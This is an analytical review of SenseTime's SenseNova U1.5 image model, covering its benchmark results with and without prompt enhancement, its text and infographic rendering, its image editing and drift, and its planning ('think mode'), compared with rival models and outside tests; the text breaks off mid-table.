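With prompt enhancement (PE), a language model expands the user's prompt into a much longer description before the image is generated. Given "a poster for a village bakery", it might add the exact wording of a headline, a loaf in the lower half, warm morning light, a cream background and two small lines with the opening hours. This leaves far less for the image model to determine, and the picture is credited with design ideas that came from the language model.

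The headline figures are averages of the English and Chinese scores. *SenseNova-U1.5* also gives results for the full release without PE, and *LLaDA-Image* (2026), a report on a rival open model, gives results for the Preview. Most of the scores for rival models in *LLaDA-Image* come from their developers, so the Preview's probably come from SenseTime.

| Qwen-Image-Bench, average of English and Chinese | U1 | U1.5 Preview | U1.5 |
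|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 47.14 | 50.09 | 52.63 |
| With prompt enhancement | – | 55.20 | 60.18 |

U1.5 scores 5.5 points higher than U1 on the original prompts, and PE adds another 7.5. The 5.5-point gain is the fair measure of how much the model improved, while the combined 13-point gain is relevant to anyone who plans to use PE.

The English results by area show where the rewriting helps:

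| Area | U1 | U1.5 | U1.5 with PE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 47.30 | 51.27 | 54.74 |
| Aesthetics | 50.30 | 55.19 | 63.72 |
| Alignment | 50.58 | 54.64 | 61.79 |
| Real-world fidelity | 43.13 | 48.67 | 53.40 |
| Creative generation | 46.15 | 51.87 | 67.89 |

The model itself improved by 4 to 6 points in every area. PE adds 16 points to creative generation but only 3.5 to technical quality. This makes sense because a better description can supply a layout or a story but can't do much to fix a badly drawn hand.

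SenseNova recommends plain prompts for clear tasks with few constraints, and PE for complicated ones that need planning. When the language model rewrites a prompt, it may add things the user did not want.

### Rivals on the same test

The first column of the next table has scores published by September 2026, averaged over the two languages. The second column's results come from *WeLM-Image* (2026), a November report on an image model that Tencent built for its messaging service WeChat.

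| Model | Access | Published by September | Tencent, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | Closed | 65.0 | 63.2 |
| Qwen-Image-3.0 | Closed | – | 61.7 |
| U1.5 with PE | Open | 60.2 | – |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | Closed | 60.0 | – |
| Nano-Banana-2.0 | Closed | 59.7 | – |
| Nano-Banana-Pro | Closed | 59.4 | 59.8 |
| Seedream-5.0-Pro | Closed | – | 59.6 |
| WeLM-Image-Turbo | Open | – | 56.0 |
| ERNIE-Image-Turbo with PE | Open | – | 55.3 |
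| LLaDA-Image | Open | 53.5 | – |
| ERNIE-Image-Turbo | Open | – | 53.3 |
| FLUX.2-dev | Open | – | 53.0 |
| U1.5 | Open | 52.6 | – |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | Open | 51.7 | 49.4 |
| Boogu-Image 0.1 Base | Open | 51.0 | 52.6 |
| Qwen-Image | Open | 48.9 | 46.3 |
| U1 | Open | 47.1 | 47.7 |

With PE, U1.5 scores about the same as Google's Nano-Banana models and well above every other open model here. Without PE, it scores in the low fifties, like several other open models, and slightly below LLaDA-Image. SenseTime's claim to the best open result therefore depends on PE, which no other open model in SenseTime's table used.

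Rival models might gain less from prompt rewriting. In Tencent's test, ERNIE-Image-Turbo improved by only 2 points with its own prompt rewriting, compared with 7.5 for U1.5. U1.5 may be better at following long, structured prompts, or SenseTime's rewriting may be better. Giving every model the same rewritten prompts would settle this. Commercial services may also rewrite prompts before generating images, so the comparison with closed models could be fairer than it looks.

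Small gaps between models mean little. Two of the six models with scores in both columns, Qwen-Image and Qwen-Image-2512, have scores that differ by more than 2 points from one column to the other, and U1 is behind Qwen-Image in one column and ahead of it in the other.

### Lettering

CVTG-2K tests pictures with two to five separate pieces of text, such as advertisements, posters and street views. Its main score, word accuracy, is the share of requested words that appear correctly in the picture. LongText-Bench tests longer passages in English and Chinese. *SenseNova-U1.5* reports these results:

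| Test | U1 | U1.5 | Nano-Banana-Pro | Seedream 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVTG-2K, word accuracy | 0.940 | 0.948 | 0.779 | 0.899 |
| LongText-Bench, English | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.976 | 0.989 |
| LongText-Bench, Chinese | 0.962 | 0.989 | 0.949 | 0.987 |

U1 already rendered text very well, so U1.5 had little room to improve. The clearest gain is in long Chinese text, where U1.5 gets 98.9% of a perfect score, up from 96.2% for U1. On the CVTG-2K benchmark, U1.5 is slightly worse than U1 on images with two or three pieces of text and better on those with four or five. With five, its word accuracy is 0.954, compared with 0.936 for U1.

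The Preview rendered text less accurately than U1, with a word accuracy of 0.887 in *LLaDA-Image*'s comparison. Accuracy later recovered, probably largely because SenseTime trained separate experts for text and infographics.

At a word accuracy of 0.948, many posters will still contain errors. If each word independently had a 94.8% chance of being right, a 20-word poster would be error-free only about a third of the time. The actual error-free share is probably higher because errors tend to cluster in difficult images, but anyone who uses U1.5 for print needs to proofread.

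The scores may also make the SenseNova models look better than they are. CVTG-2K and LongText-Bench measure something very similar to the text score that SenseTime used in reinforcement learning, so training prepared both U1 and U1.5 for this kind of test. Nano-Banana-Pro scores far below U1.5 on CVTG-2K but well above it on infographics, where legible words are only part of the task.

### Infographics

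BizGenEval tests infographics and commercial designs, with an easy and a hard half. On the hard half, *SenseNova-U1.5* gives these scores out of 100:

| Part of the hard half | U1 | U1.5 | U1.5 with PE | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 61.6 | 78.1 | 82.5 | 88.5 |
| Attributes | 47.5 | 55.9 | 66.5 | 81.9 |
| Text | 46.3 | 66.6 | 67.4 | 83.9 |
| Knowledge | 3.5 | 4.8 | 72.0 | 74.2 |
| Average | 39.7 | 51.4 | 72.2 | 82.1 |

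The improvement in text, from 46.3 to 66.6, comes from the model itself, since PE adds less than a point. In the knowledge part, U1.5 almost always fails without PE when a picture requires specialist facts, but PE raises its score from 4.8 to 72.0. The language model presumably works out the facts and writes them into the prompt, so the image model only has to copy them. The knowledge part accounts for most of PE's effect on the BizGenEval average.

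Older open models do much worse on the hard half. Qwen-Image averages 2.8 and FLUX.2-dev 4.9, so U1 was already unusually strong for an open model.

*IGenBench* (2026) is a stricter test. It uses 600 varied cases of 30 types, selected from 40,000 real infographics, with prompts that give the data and design of each. It checks each generated picture with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the title is right or whether the bars match the numbers. It reports both the share of all questions passed and the share of pictures that pass all their questions.

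| IGenBench | Questions passed | Whole pictures correct |
|---|---|---|
| U1 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| U1.5 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| U1.5 with PE | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-Image-3.0 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Nano-Banana-Pro | 0.90 | 0.49 |

U1 passed half of the questions but got only about 24 of the 600 infographics completely right. An infographic with one wrong figure is often unusable, so the second column is closer to what a user cares about. At these rates, a user would need on average about 25 attempts to get one correct infographic from U1, about 12 from U1.5, and about six from U1.5 with PE. The actual number depends heavily on the infographic, because simple charts succeed more often and some complicated ones may never come out right. The user also has to check every attempt, which can take longer than generating it.

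U1.5 passes 88% of the questions about decoration and 83% of those about titles, but only 33% of those about data encoding (whether shapes and sizes represent the numbers correctly). PE raises the data encoding score to 47%. U1.5's infographics therefore tend to look finished but contain incorrect charts. For real data, it is safer to draw the chart with ordinary plotting software and use U1.5 for the design around it.

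SenseTime also made an infographic version of U1. SenseNova reports that this version passed 69.5% of IGenBench's questions and got 17.0% of images entirely right, both better than U1.5 without PE. But it scored 46.6 on the hard half of BizGenEval, below U1.5's 51.4. If SenseNova tested the infographic version without PE, SenseTime traded some reliability with charts for a model that is good at more things.

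### What other companies found

Nearly all the SenseNova scores so far come from SenseTime. The most useful outside check is in *WeLM-Image*. Tencent's figures for U1 differ from SenseTime's on every test the two share, so it evidently ran the model itself:

| Test of U1 | SenseTime | Tencent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Bench | 47.14 | 47.72 |
| GenEval | 0.91 | 0.857 |
| DPG-Bench | 87.78 | 86.38 |
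| CVTG-2K, word accuracy | 0.940 | 0.895 |
| LongText-Bench, English | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| LongText-Bench, Chinese | 0.962 | 0.756 |

Tencent's tests support U1's overall quality score and its strength in short pieces of text, where it scored 0.895, close to GPT-Image-2's 0.901. But Tencent found about 24% of the long Chinese text wrong or missing, while SenseTime found about 4%.

Tencent's tests do not seem harsh in general. On the same Chinese test, Tencent gave Boogu-Image 0.1 Base 0.971, compared with 0.969 in SenseTime's table, and Qwen-Image 0.932, compared with 0.946. Picture size may explain U1's result. Tencent timed the models on pictures of at most 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and if it also used that size for the quality tests, U1 was working well below the sizes SenseNova recommends. Complicated Chinese characters would be affected most, because each would cover fewer visual tokens.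 Tencent competes with SenseTime and had no reason to search for U1's best settings, but ordinary users may not find them either.

Tencent's results also suggest that U1 was better at following instructions than at making attractive pictures. On WeGenBench, which has 4,000 Chinese and English prompts, U1 was near the top of the open models for matching the prompt but second to last of all the models for aesthetics. It came last on PRISM-Bench, which also judges style and composition. SenseTime trained an aesthetics expert for U1.5, and the aesthetics score on Qwen-Image-Bench rose by about 5 points without PE. Tencent tested only U1, so its results don't confirm that improvement.

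Wiro, a company that hosts U1, tried it on five layouts. The headline of a fashion poster came out well, but the small labels in a heat pump diagram were soft and the small print on a settings screen was uneven. This is weak evidence because Wiro has an interest in the model and made only five pictures, but the results fit the pattern in the larger tests.

None of these tests covers 4K images. SenseTime generated its test images for U1 at 2K and shrank them for scoring, which hides small defects. Scores obtained this way can't show how good U1.5's images look at full size on a large screen or in print.

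### The faults SenseNova lists

The SenseNova team names three weaknesses in the pictures U1.5 generates, apart from the excessive colour and detail that strong guidance can cause. Text may contain errors when it is dense, long or small, or when it mixes Chinese and English. Counts, alignment and the order of importance in a layout may be wrong when a prompt specifies many details. Small faces, hands, limbs and fine structures may be unstable.

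U1.5 Lite scores 0.99 on LongText-Bench, which mainly checks whether a passage of text is correct. Its results are far lower on infographics, which also need many small labels in the right places.

U1.5 scores 0.92 overall on GenEval and 0.93 for counting. On GenEval2, a newer and harder version, its counting score drops to 0.77, and it scores only 0.41 for actions between objects. Its overall GenEval2 score is 0.55, up from 0.43 for U1, and PE raises it to 0.71. PE may help with counting by rewriting "seven apples" as a row of four above a row of three.

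*LLaDA-Image* treats GenEval and DPG-Bench, a test of long and detailed prompts, as outdated. Many models now score close to the maximum, and their ranking can differ a lot from people's preferences. U1.5 scores only 0.01 higher than U1 on GenEval and 0.33 points out of 100 higher on DPG-Bench, but it may have improved more than these gains suggest.

Image models in general often draw hands and limbs badly. When Li and colleagues tested 18 models, the best score for anatomy was 20.9. Since an acceptable picture scores at least 60, even that model must have failed on anatomy in about two thirds of the relevant pictures. Anatomy is only one of the 56 points tested, so a model can have a respectable overall score and still draw hands with six fingers.

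SenseNova's list of weaknesses omits the limited variety among images that U1.5 makes from the same prompt. OneIG-Bench, a general test of image generation, includes a measure of this variety. U1.5 scores 0.159 for English prompts, slightly below U1's 0.166 and well below Nano-Banana-Pro's 0.247. A user who dislikes the first image may get a similar one on the next try, and changing the prompt is likely to help more than changing the seed.

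### How U1.6 corrects its own text

U1.6, the November successor, deals with text errors by proofreading its first picture against the user's prompt. According to 經濟通, it checks for blurred text, wrong or garbled characters, misspelled English and muddled numbering, then writes specific suggestions for changes. It uses the original prompt, the first picture and these suggestions to draw a new version.

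A model that both understands and generates images is well suited to correcting text in them, because its generation branch can use the corrections directly through attention. A separate proofreading program could also find the errors, but it would then have to convert them into instructions for the image generator.

IT之家 reports that self-correction raised U1.6's score on dense infographics in the UltraTextBench test from 86.04 to 92.28. If the maximum score is 100, this closes about 45% of the gap to a perfect score. Both scores are for U1.6, so they show the effect of self-correction, not the improvement over U1.5. In SenseTime's internal user tests, U1.6 scored about 10% higher than U1.5 for aesthetics.

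The test probably comes from *UltraText Bench* (2026), which has 432 prompts in 24 categories, including shop signs, invoices and computer code. Each category has only 18 prompts, nine in each of two languages. If SenseTime used only the infographic category, a few images could account for much of the gain.

Self-correction also takes more than twice as long as drawing once, because the model has to read the first picture and write comments on it before drawing again. It can only fix mistakes it detects, and the redrawn picture may contain new ones.

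## Editing images and controlling where changes happen

U1.5 edits a photograph by generating a new image from noise, using the photograph as a reference. It cannot copy pixels from the original, so it regenerates even the parts that should stay the same.

### One edit, step by step

Suppose a user wants to make a man's grey jacket blue in a 4,000 by 3,000 pixel photograph. SenseNova's U1.5 model card includes a suitable instruction: "Change the jacket to cobalt blue. Preserve the face, pose, background, lighting, and framing."

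1. The program chooses the size of the new picture. By default, SenseNova's editing script keeps the proportions of the source, scales the area to about that of a 2,048-pixel square and rounds both sides to multiples of 32. Here that gives 2,368 by 1,760 pixels.
2. The program shrinks the photograph to about the same area, and the patch layers turn it into roughly 4,070 tokens. The understanding branch processes these tokens and then the words of the instruction, and the program caches the keys and values.
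3. The program prepares a second cache for guidance, with the photograph but without the instruction.
4. The generation branch starts from pure noise. At each of the 50 steps, every noisy token can use the photograph, the instruction and the rest of the new picture.
5. The pixel decoder writes out the whole picture, including the face and the background.

Matching patches in the original photograph and the edited image share row and column numbers, so to keep a patch of wall unchanged, the network only has to find the matching patch in the photograph and reproduce it. But it works from token vectors, which may have lost some detail. The NEO-unify prototype's reconstructions were typically off by about 7 levels out of 255. The finished model may do better, but hair, fabric or distant leaves can still look plausible while differing slightly from the original.

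The new picture in this example also has only about 35% as many pixels as the original, so it loses some fine detail even if the edit is otherwise perfect. A user can request a larger size. DiffSynth-Studio does not take the size from the source image, according to its documentation page, *SenseNova-U1*, so the user has to set it. Otherwise, the program defaults to a 2,048-pixel square, which would force the model to reframe or distort a landscape photograph.

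### Pushing away from the unchanged photograph

During editing, the comparison pass used for guidance receives the photograph but not the instruction. According to DiffSynth-Studio, this pushes the output away from the unchanged input.

In the comparison pass, the network receives only the source picture, so its best prediction is an average of the edits people might request. Most edits leave most of a picture unchanged, so this average is close to the original for most pixels, but it doesn't match it exactly.

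The table shows how guidance at the default strength of 4 would affect three invented colour values, on the scale from −1 to 1:

| Colour value | Predicted without the instruction | Predicted with it | After guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue in the jacket | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Blue in a wall the instruction does not affect | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Blue in a wall it affects slightly | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

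Guidance strengthens the change to the jacket and has no effect where the two predictions agree. It also multiplies side effects by four. In the last row, a difference of about one level out of 255 becomes five, which is enough to tint a plain wall. If an edit changes colours all over the picture, lowering the guidance strength may help.

For complex edits, SenseNova recommends stating what should stay unchanged. This should help because only one of the two passes includes the instruction, so guidance strengthens the effect of the list of things to preserve as well as that of the requested change. Framing is worth listing because a model that draws a new picture can easily zoom in a little or shift the subject. SenseNova's cookbook for U1.5 also has an optional prompt-enhancement recipe for complicated edits.

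### Pointing at part of the picture

Words are a clumsy way to pick out one of six identical chairs. The official add-on for ComfyUI therefore accepts three kinds of region control, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *SenseNova-U1.5 in ComfyUI* (2026), which covers the version for the Preview:

- A bounding box is a rectangle around the object or area to change.
- A visual marker is a sign on the picture itself, such as a circle or an arrow.
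- A mask covers the exact shape of the area, which suits irregular objects such as a tree or a head of hair.

The full release also supports boxes and markers. The model's training data includes many infographic edits that change one part of a crowded layout.

The network takes in only pixels and words, so a circle drawn on a photograph goes through the same patch layers as the rest of the image. The model has to learn to treat the circle as part of the request and leave it out of the result. If a trace remains, the user can ask in the instruction for it to be removed.

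A box marks where the model should make the change, but the generation branch still draws every patch, inside and outside the box. Region control should therefore reduce mistakes such as recolouring the wrong chair, but it can't guarantee that the other chairs stay identical down to the pixel.

### Using several pictures

A user can also supply several source pictures. The program numbers them in the order given, so the instruction can refer to Figure 1 and Figure 2. In DiffSynth-Studio's example, the model recolours a dress in Figure 1 to match a colour in Figure 2. ComfyUI Wiki reported in August that the official ComfyUI add-on for the full release accepts up to ten ordered pictures.

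According to the guide SenseNova published with U1's code, the new picture takes its proportions from the first input unless the user sets a size. So the picture to be edited should usually come first.

More pictures also mean less detail from each. The automatic setting in U1's script keeps one or two inputs at up to 2,048 by 2,048 pixels. With more than two, it divides the area of two such squares among them:

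| Source pictures | Largest square for each, in pixels | Tokens for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 2,048 × 2,048 | 4,096 |
| 4 | about 1,448 × 1,448 | about 2,050 |
| 10 | about 916 × 916 | about 820 |

A face 400 pixels wide in a full-size source spans about 12 patches. With ten sources, the same face shrinks to about 180 pixels and spans fewer than six, which leaves much less information for keeping the person recognisable. SenseNova describes the limit as a conservative default, and users with enough memory can raise it. Cropping each source to the part that matters also helps and needs less memory than raising the limit, because the available tokens then cover the face or the coat instead of the background.

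### What the editing tests measure

SenseTime reports two main editing scores, and an AI model does the grading in both tests.

The ImgEdit test covers nine types of edit, from adding an object to changing a person's action. One of OpenAI's GPT models grades each result from 1 to 5 on whether it follows the instruction, how good the edit looks and how well it preserves other details. Researchers at Peking University and two other institutions introduced the test in *ImgEdit: A Unified Image Editing Dataset and Benchmark* because they thought a lack of good data and adequate tests was holding back open editing models.

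GEdit-Bench uses requests from real users, and "EN" refers to the version with English instructions. A GPT model gives each result two scores out of 10, one for semantic consistency (making the requested change without changing too much else) and one for perceptual quality (looking natural and free of defects). The overall score for each picture is the geometric mean of the two, so a picture that looks good but ignores the instruction still gets a low score.

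The SenseNova scores below come from ComfyUI Wiki. The scores for Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, an open Alibaba model made specifically for editing, come from *SenseNova-U1*, SenseTime's May 2026 technical report.

| Test | U1 | U1.5 Preview | U1.5 | Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgEdit (maximum 5) | 3.90 | 4.37 | 4.59 | 4.51 |
| GEdit-Bench-EN (maximum 10) | 7.47 | 8.14 | 8.26 | 7.88 |

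U1 was well behind the best dedicated editors, but U1.5 scores higher on both tests than every model in the May report's tables, including closed models such as Nano-Banana-Pro (4.37 and 7.74). Newer editors have come out since then, so U1.5 may not be the best editor available now.

It is less certain that the same judge scored every model. U1's scores are the same in the May report and the August comparison, which suggests that SenseTime regards its own three results as comparable. But the report does not name the judge used for each rival's score. This matters most for ImgEdit, because its developers used GPT-4o and some later comparisons used GPT-4.1. A change of judge could easily produce U1.5's lead of 0.08 over Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 on that benchmark, but the lead of 0.38 on GEdit-Bench is harder to explain that way.

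SenseTime also trained U1.5's editing expert on grades from a vision-language model, using criteria much like those of the two tests. The expert may have learned habits that raise its scores from AI judges but that people don't notice or care about. A judge that grades a whole picture on a short scale is also unlikely to detect a wall that has become five levels bluer. High scores on these tests are therefore good evidence that U1.5 usually makes the right change, but weaker evidence that it leaves the rest of the image unchanged. Comparing the pixels outside the edited area with the original would test that directly.

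The Preview was also tested on WeEdit, which covers changing the text inside pictures. According to ComfyUI Wiki, it averaged 6.852, ahead of Qwen-Image-2 and two dedicated editors, FireRed-Image-Edit and LongCat-Image-Edit. LongCat-Image-Edit had beaten U1 on ImgEdit by 4.45 to 3.90. The SenseNova models are especially good at editing text, so the WeEdit result probably doesn't apply to editing portraits or landscapes.

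### Was the editing data to blame?

*SenseNova-U1* attributes U1's gap mainly to its editing data, which came largely from open sources and lacked variety. The report also mentions that U1 had no large-scale training on people's preferences for edits. Its reinforcement learning covered only generating images from text.

The ImgEdit results by type of edit show where U1 was weak:

| Type of edit | U1 | Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | Gap |
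|---|---|---|---|
| Change the style | 4.85 | 4.89 | 0.04 |
| Change the background | 4.18 | 4.36 | 0.18 |
| Replace an object | 4.32 | 4.70 | 0.38 |
| Change an action | 4.41 | 4.81 | 0.40 |
| Adjust an object | 4.15 | 4.57 | 0.42 |
| Add an object | 3.83 | 4.54 | 0.71 |
| Extract an object | 3.12 | 4.13 | 1.01 |
| Combine several edits | 3.03 | 4.16 | 1.13 |
| Remove an object | 3.26 | 4.46 | 1.20 |

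U1 was almost level on style, where the whole picture changes and small deviations from the source hardly matter. It did worst at removing objects, which requires filling in what was behind the object without changing the surroundings. Poor or scarce training examples of removal could explain only part of this, because U1's A3B version scored 3.91 on removal, 0.65 higher than the 8B version, and the report describes a single editing collection for both.

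The later gains fit SenseTime's account fairly well. About two thirds of the improvement on ImgEdit and 85% of the improvement on GEdit-Bench came with the Preview, for which SenseTime had cleaned and expanded the editing data. The rest came with the full release, which added the editing expert and with it the missing preference training. SenseTime didn't give editing a larger share of the training. In joint mid-training, for example, that share fell from 24% for U1 to 20% for U1.5, which suggests the gains came from better examples rather than more of them.

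But the GEdit-Bench scores suggest that something besides the editing data also helped. U1 trailed Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 almost entirely because of perceptual quality, where it scored 7.49 against 8.20. On semantic consistency it was nearly level, at 8.27 against 8.30. If the Preview's perceptual quality had stayed at 7.49, its overall score of 8.14 would have required a semantic consistency of at least 8.8, and no model in the May table exceeded 8.39. So the Preview's edited pictures almost certainly looked better than U1's. Either cleaner data or the Preview's new pixel decoder could explain the improvement.

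Reinforcement learning can also improve image editing. *UniGen-1.5* describes an Apple model that scores 4.31 on ImgEdit. Its developers used the same reward models to train image generation and editing, and found that this improved both. They also added a short training stage on understanding editing instructions, which they considered essential for the reinforcement learning to work.

SenseTime's explanation is therefore plausible but untested. Retraining U1 on the new editing data with its old decoder would show how much the data contributed.

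### Drift

The SenseNova team warns that U1.5 may drift, gradually changing things the user didn't ask it to change. For example, a face may look a little less like the person after each edit. This may happen in broad edits, edits over several turns and edits with several source pictures, especially when many regions have to stay the same.

When an image is edited repeatedly, each result becomes the source for the next edit, so the model copies its own errors and adds new ones. Suppose each edit changes the colour values in an area that should stay the same by about 7 levels out of 255, as in the prototype's reconstructions. After four edits, the typical error would be about 14 levels if the errors were random and independent. If they all went in the same direction, such as towards stronger colours, it would be about 28, which is easy to see.

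When an edit uses several source pictures, each may have fewer tokens, and the model also has to keep track of which face, coat or background comes from which picture. In a broad edit, such as turning a summer street into a winter one, nearly every patch has to change in some ways and stay the same in others. Snow should cover the roofs, but windows and shop signs should stay where they are.

Starting each new version from the original photograph keeps errors from building up. A user who wants a blue jacket and a red hat can ask for both in one instruction, although a long list of changes may itself cause drift. For a small local edit, the safest method is to paste the edited area back onto the original in an image editor. ComfyUI users can do this in the same workflow because the SenseNova add-on works with the program's ordinary image-processing tools. The pasted area will fit only if the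 model has kept the framing, and a soft edge helps hide small differences in colour.

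## Understanding images and reasoning before drawing

U1 answers questions about images slightly better than Qwen3-VL-8B, an Alibaba model built on the same language model, and slightly worse than Alibaba's newer Qwen3.5-9B. U1's understanding branch can also write a plan for a picture before the generation branch starts drawing. U1.5 has this "think mode" too, but most of the measurements are for U1.

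### Questions about pictures

In SenseTime's tests, U1 reasoned in writing before it answered. Each exchange could run to 40,960 tokens, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the answers. For rival models, SenseTime used official scores where they existed and otherwise ran the models itself. The May technical report, *SenseNova-U1*, gives these results:

| Test | What it covers | U1 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
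|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | University-level questions with images | 74.78 | 74.10 | 78.40 |
| MMMU-Pro | A harder version of MMMU | 67.69 | 60.40 | 70.10 |
| MathVision | Competition mathematics with diagrams | 75.82 | 62.70 | 78.90 |
| AI2D | School science diagrams | 91.74 | 84.90 | 90.20 |
| HallusionBench | Resisting illusions and false assumptions | 67.75 | 65.40 | 69.30 |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images | 82.10 | 81.90 | 89.20 |
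| InfoVQA | Questions about infographics | 82.46 | 86.00 | 90.76 |

U1's lead over Qwen3-VL-8B on MMMU is about six questions out of the standard 900, which could easily be chance. Its 13-point lead on MathVision is much less likely to be. SenseTime treats the mathematics result as evidence for working without a vision encoder, but the two models also had different training data, which could explain the lead just as well.

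U1 is weak on InfoVQA. Its large patches may reduce accuracy on crowded pages, since a single patch can contain several small letters, but they don't prevent the model from reading text in general. U1's A3B version uses the same patch size and scores 91.90 on OCRBench, slightly above the 91.00 of a larger Qwen3.5 model, but only 83.04 on InfoVQA. Too little training on infographics isn't an obvious explanation, because they made up 14% of the pre-training data for understanding.

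U1 does best on spatial tests:

| Test | What it covers | U1 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | Sizes, distances and layouts in videos of rooms | 62.66 | 56.61 | 55.67 |
| ViewSpatial | Directions from different viewpoints | 56.19 | 47.25 | 48.19 |
| MindCube-Tiny | Working out a scene from a few views | 62.01 | 43.17 | 57.59 |
| 3DSR-Bench | Positions and orientations of objects in 3D | 64.88 | 54.48 | 56.77 |

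U1 beat the Qwen models on VSI-Bench using 32 frames from each video, while they received 128, the number they needed for their best results. SenseTime again credits the architecture, but spatial questions also made up about 15% of the fine-tuning data for understanding, more than any other named category. Training a model with a vision encoder on the same data would show how much the architecture contributed.

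U1 also keeps most of a language model's ordinary abilities. It scores 81.44 on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, between Qwen3-VL-8B (77.30) and Qwen3.5-9B (82.50). It outscores both on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, with 67.01. On τ²-Bench, where a model handles customer requests with software tools, it scores 71.70, below Qwen3.5-9B's 79.10. SenseTime attributes the remaining gap on such tasks partly to its decision to prioritize image generation.

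### Did U1.5 keep these skills?

In the September report, U1.5 scores within a point of U1 on both MMMU and OCRBench, so the longer training in drawing did little damage to general understanding. Neither test measures spatial reasoning, though, and U1's OCRBench score didn't predict its trouble with infographics.

Others say little about U1.5's ability to understand images. The benchmarks ComfyUI Wiki listed at the August release cover only drawing and editing, and SGLang's SenseNova guide introduces U1.5 as a text-to-image model. Anyone who wants U1.5 to read documents or judge distances should test it on their own material first.

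### Planning a picture in words

With think mode on, U1.5 writes a plan before it draws, describing aspects of the picture such as composition, surroundings and lighting. The plan can be up to 1,024 tokens long. The understanding branch adds the plan's keys and values to the cache, and the generation branch then draws from both the prompt and the plan.

In one example from the U1 model card, also titled *SenseNova-U1*, the prompt is for a piece of dry wood and an iron block in a tank of water, with no positions specified. In its plan, the model reasons that wood floats because it is less dense than water, while iron sinks. It then chooses an eye-level view and soft light from the left, and finishes with a short new prompt that puts the wood at the surface and the iron at the bottom. For "a typical dish from the country where Naples is located", the model infers that it should draw a Neapolitan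 pizza.

According to DiffSynth-Studio's documentation page, *SenseNova-U1*, U1.5 always picks the most probable next token in think mode, so the same prompt should lead to the same plan. A new seed changes the picture but not the plan, which may further limit the variety among pictures from one prompt.

Guidance strengthens the effect of both the prompt and the plan, including any mistakes in the plan. DiffSynth-Studio does not show the plan to the user, which makes such mistakes harder to trace.

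The plan takes up little memory, at most about 176 megabytes of cache. Writing it can be slow on a small graphics card, because every token has to go through the large layer that converts vectors into words. Think mode is off by default, and DiffSynth-Studio leaves it out of its low-memory scripts.

One outside developer made a smaller copy of SenseNova U1.5 by removing only that layer. The copy can still draw and edit images, because the understanding branch can still process a prompt. But it can't write text, so it has no think mode and can't answer questions or produce text mixed with pictures.

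### How much planning helps

SenseTime measured the effect on U1's SFT version, the one from before reinforcement learning. WISE tests whether pictures reflect facts that the prompt only implies:

| WISE area | Without a plan | With a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Time | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Space | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Biology | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Chemistry | 0.66 | 0.77 |
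| Overall | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Planning helps most with culture, biology and chemistry, where stating a fact in words can determine what belongs in the picture. With a plan, U1 scores close to GPT-Image-1 (0.80) but still below Nano-Banana-Pro (0.87). BAGEL gains even more from reasoning first, rising from 0.49 to 0.70, so the benefit isn't specific to SenseTime's design.

RISEBench applies the same idea to editing. The model has to work out the result of a change, such as what a bowl of fruit will look like in two weeks, before drawing it. U1's overall score rises from 23.9 to 26.9 when it plans first. Its score rises from 22.4 to 31.8 on edits about time and from 11.8 to 15.3 on edits about logic, but doesn't change on edits about cause or space.

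This gain comes from very few edits. Scores in the time and logic categories move in steps of about 1.2 points, which implies around 85 edits in each. Planning therefore added about eight correct edits in one and three in the other, and some of that could be luck. The A3B version gained more, going from 25.3 to 30.0, which makes a real effect more likely.

Even without a plan, U1 scores 23.9 on RISEBench, compared with 19.4 for Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, although it does worse than that model on ordinary edits. U1's training probably helped, since its editing data included changes that require reasoning. The best closed model in the comparison, GPT-Image-1.5, scores 50.0.

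Think mode works much like prompt enhancement, except that U1.5 writes the plan itself instead of relying on another language model. The generation branch uses the plan's keys and values in the same way, whichever model wrote it. The WISE result therefore shows that U1 has enough knowledge to plan a picture and can follow its own plan, but not that both skills need to be in one network. To test that, SenseTime would have to compare U1's plans with those of a separate language model of similar size, using the same generator for both.

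### Text and pictures in one answer

U1 can also alternate between writing and drawing in one answer, and each new part can use the pictures already finished. SenseTime says that keeping everything in one context makes the style more consistent from one picture to the next.

About 44% of the training data for this skill came from everyday material, including tutorials and picture books. Another 29% was infographics, 19% came from video, and 8% was reasoning problems with the steps written out.

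OpenING grades such answers on seven criteria, including completeness, correctness and consistency across steps. U1's SFT version scored 9.07 when it reasoned first, compared with 8.85 for the original Nano-Banana and 8.20 for GPT-4o paired with the image generator DALL-E 3. U1 scored higher than Nano-Banana on quality (9.03 against 8.58) but lower on completeness (9.14 against 9.34) and correctness (9.08 against 9.17).

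This is a good result against fairly old competition. DALL-E 3 dates from 2023, and SenseTime's comparison doesn't include Nano-Banana-Pro. The comparison also lacks an OpenING score for U1 without reasoning, so it is unclear how much planning contributed to the result.

### Do understanding and drawing help each other?

SenseTime claims that U1 achieves "genuine synergy" between understanding and generating images, rather than just being able to do both. U1's joint training gives this claim limited support, since it kept understanding stable but wasn't shown to improve it.

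*RealUnify* (2025) argues that text-to-image tests, including WISE, show little about whether image understanding and generation help each other. Its own test therefore has two parts. In one, the model needs knowledge or reasoning to work out what to draw. In the other, it answers questions that should be easier with a drawing.

U1's SFT version averages 52.4 over both halves, ahead of BAGEL, the next best model in SenseTime's comparison, at 42.9. It scores 55.7 against 47.7 when understanding should help drawing. The other half has four kinds of task:

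| RealUnify: drawing should help understanding | U1, SFT version | BAGEL |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing a scrambled picture | 36 | 38 |
| Tracking a series of changes | 63 | 25 |
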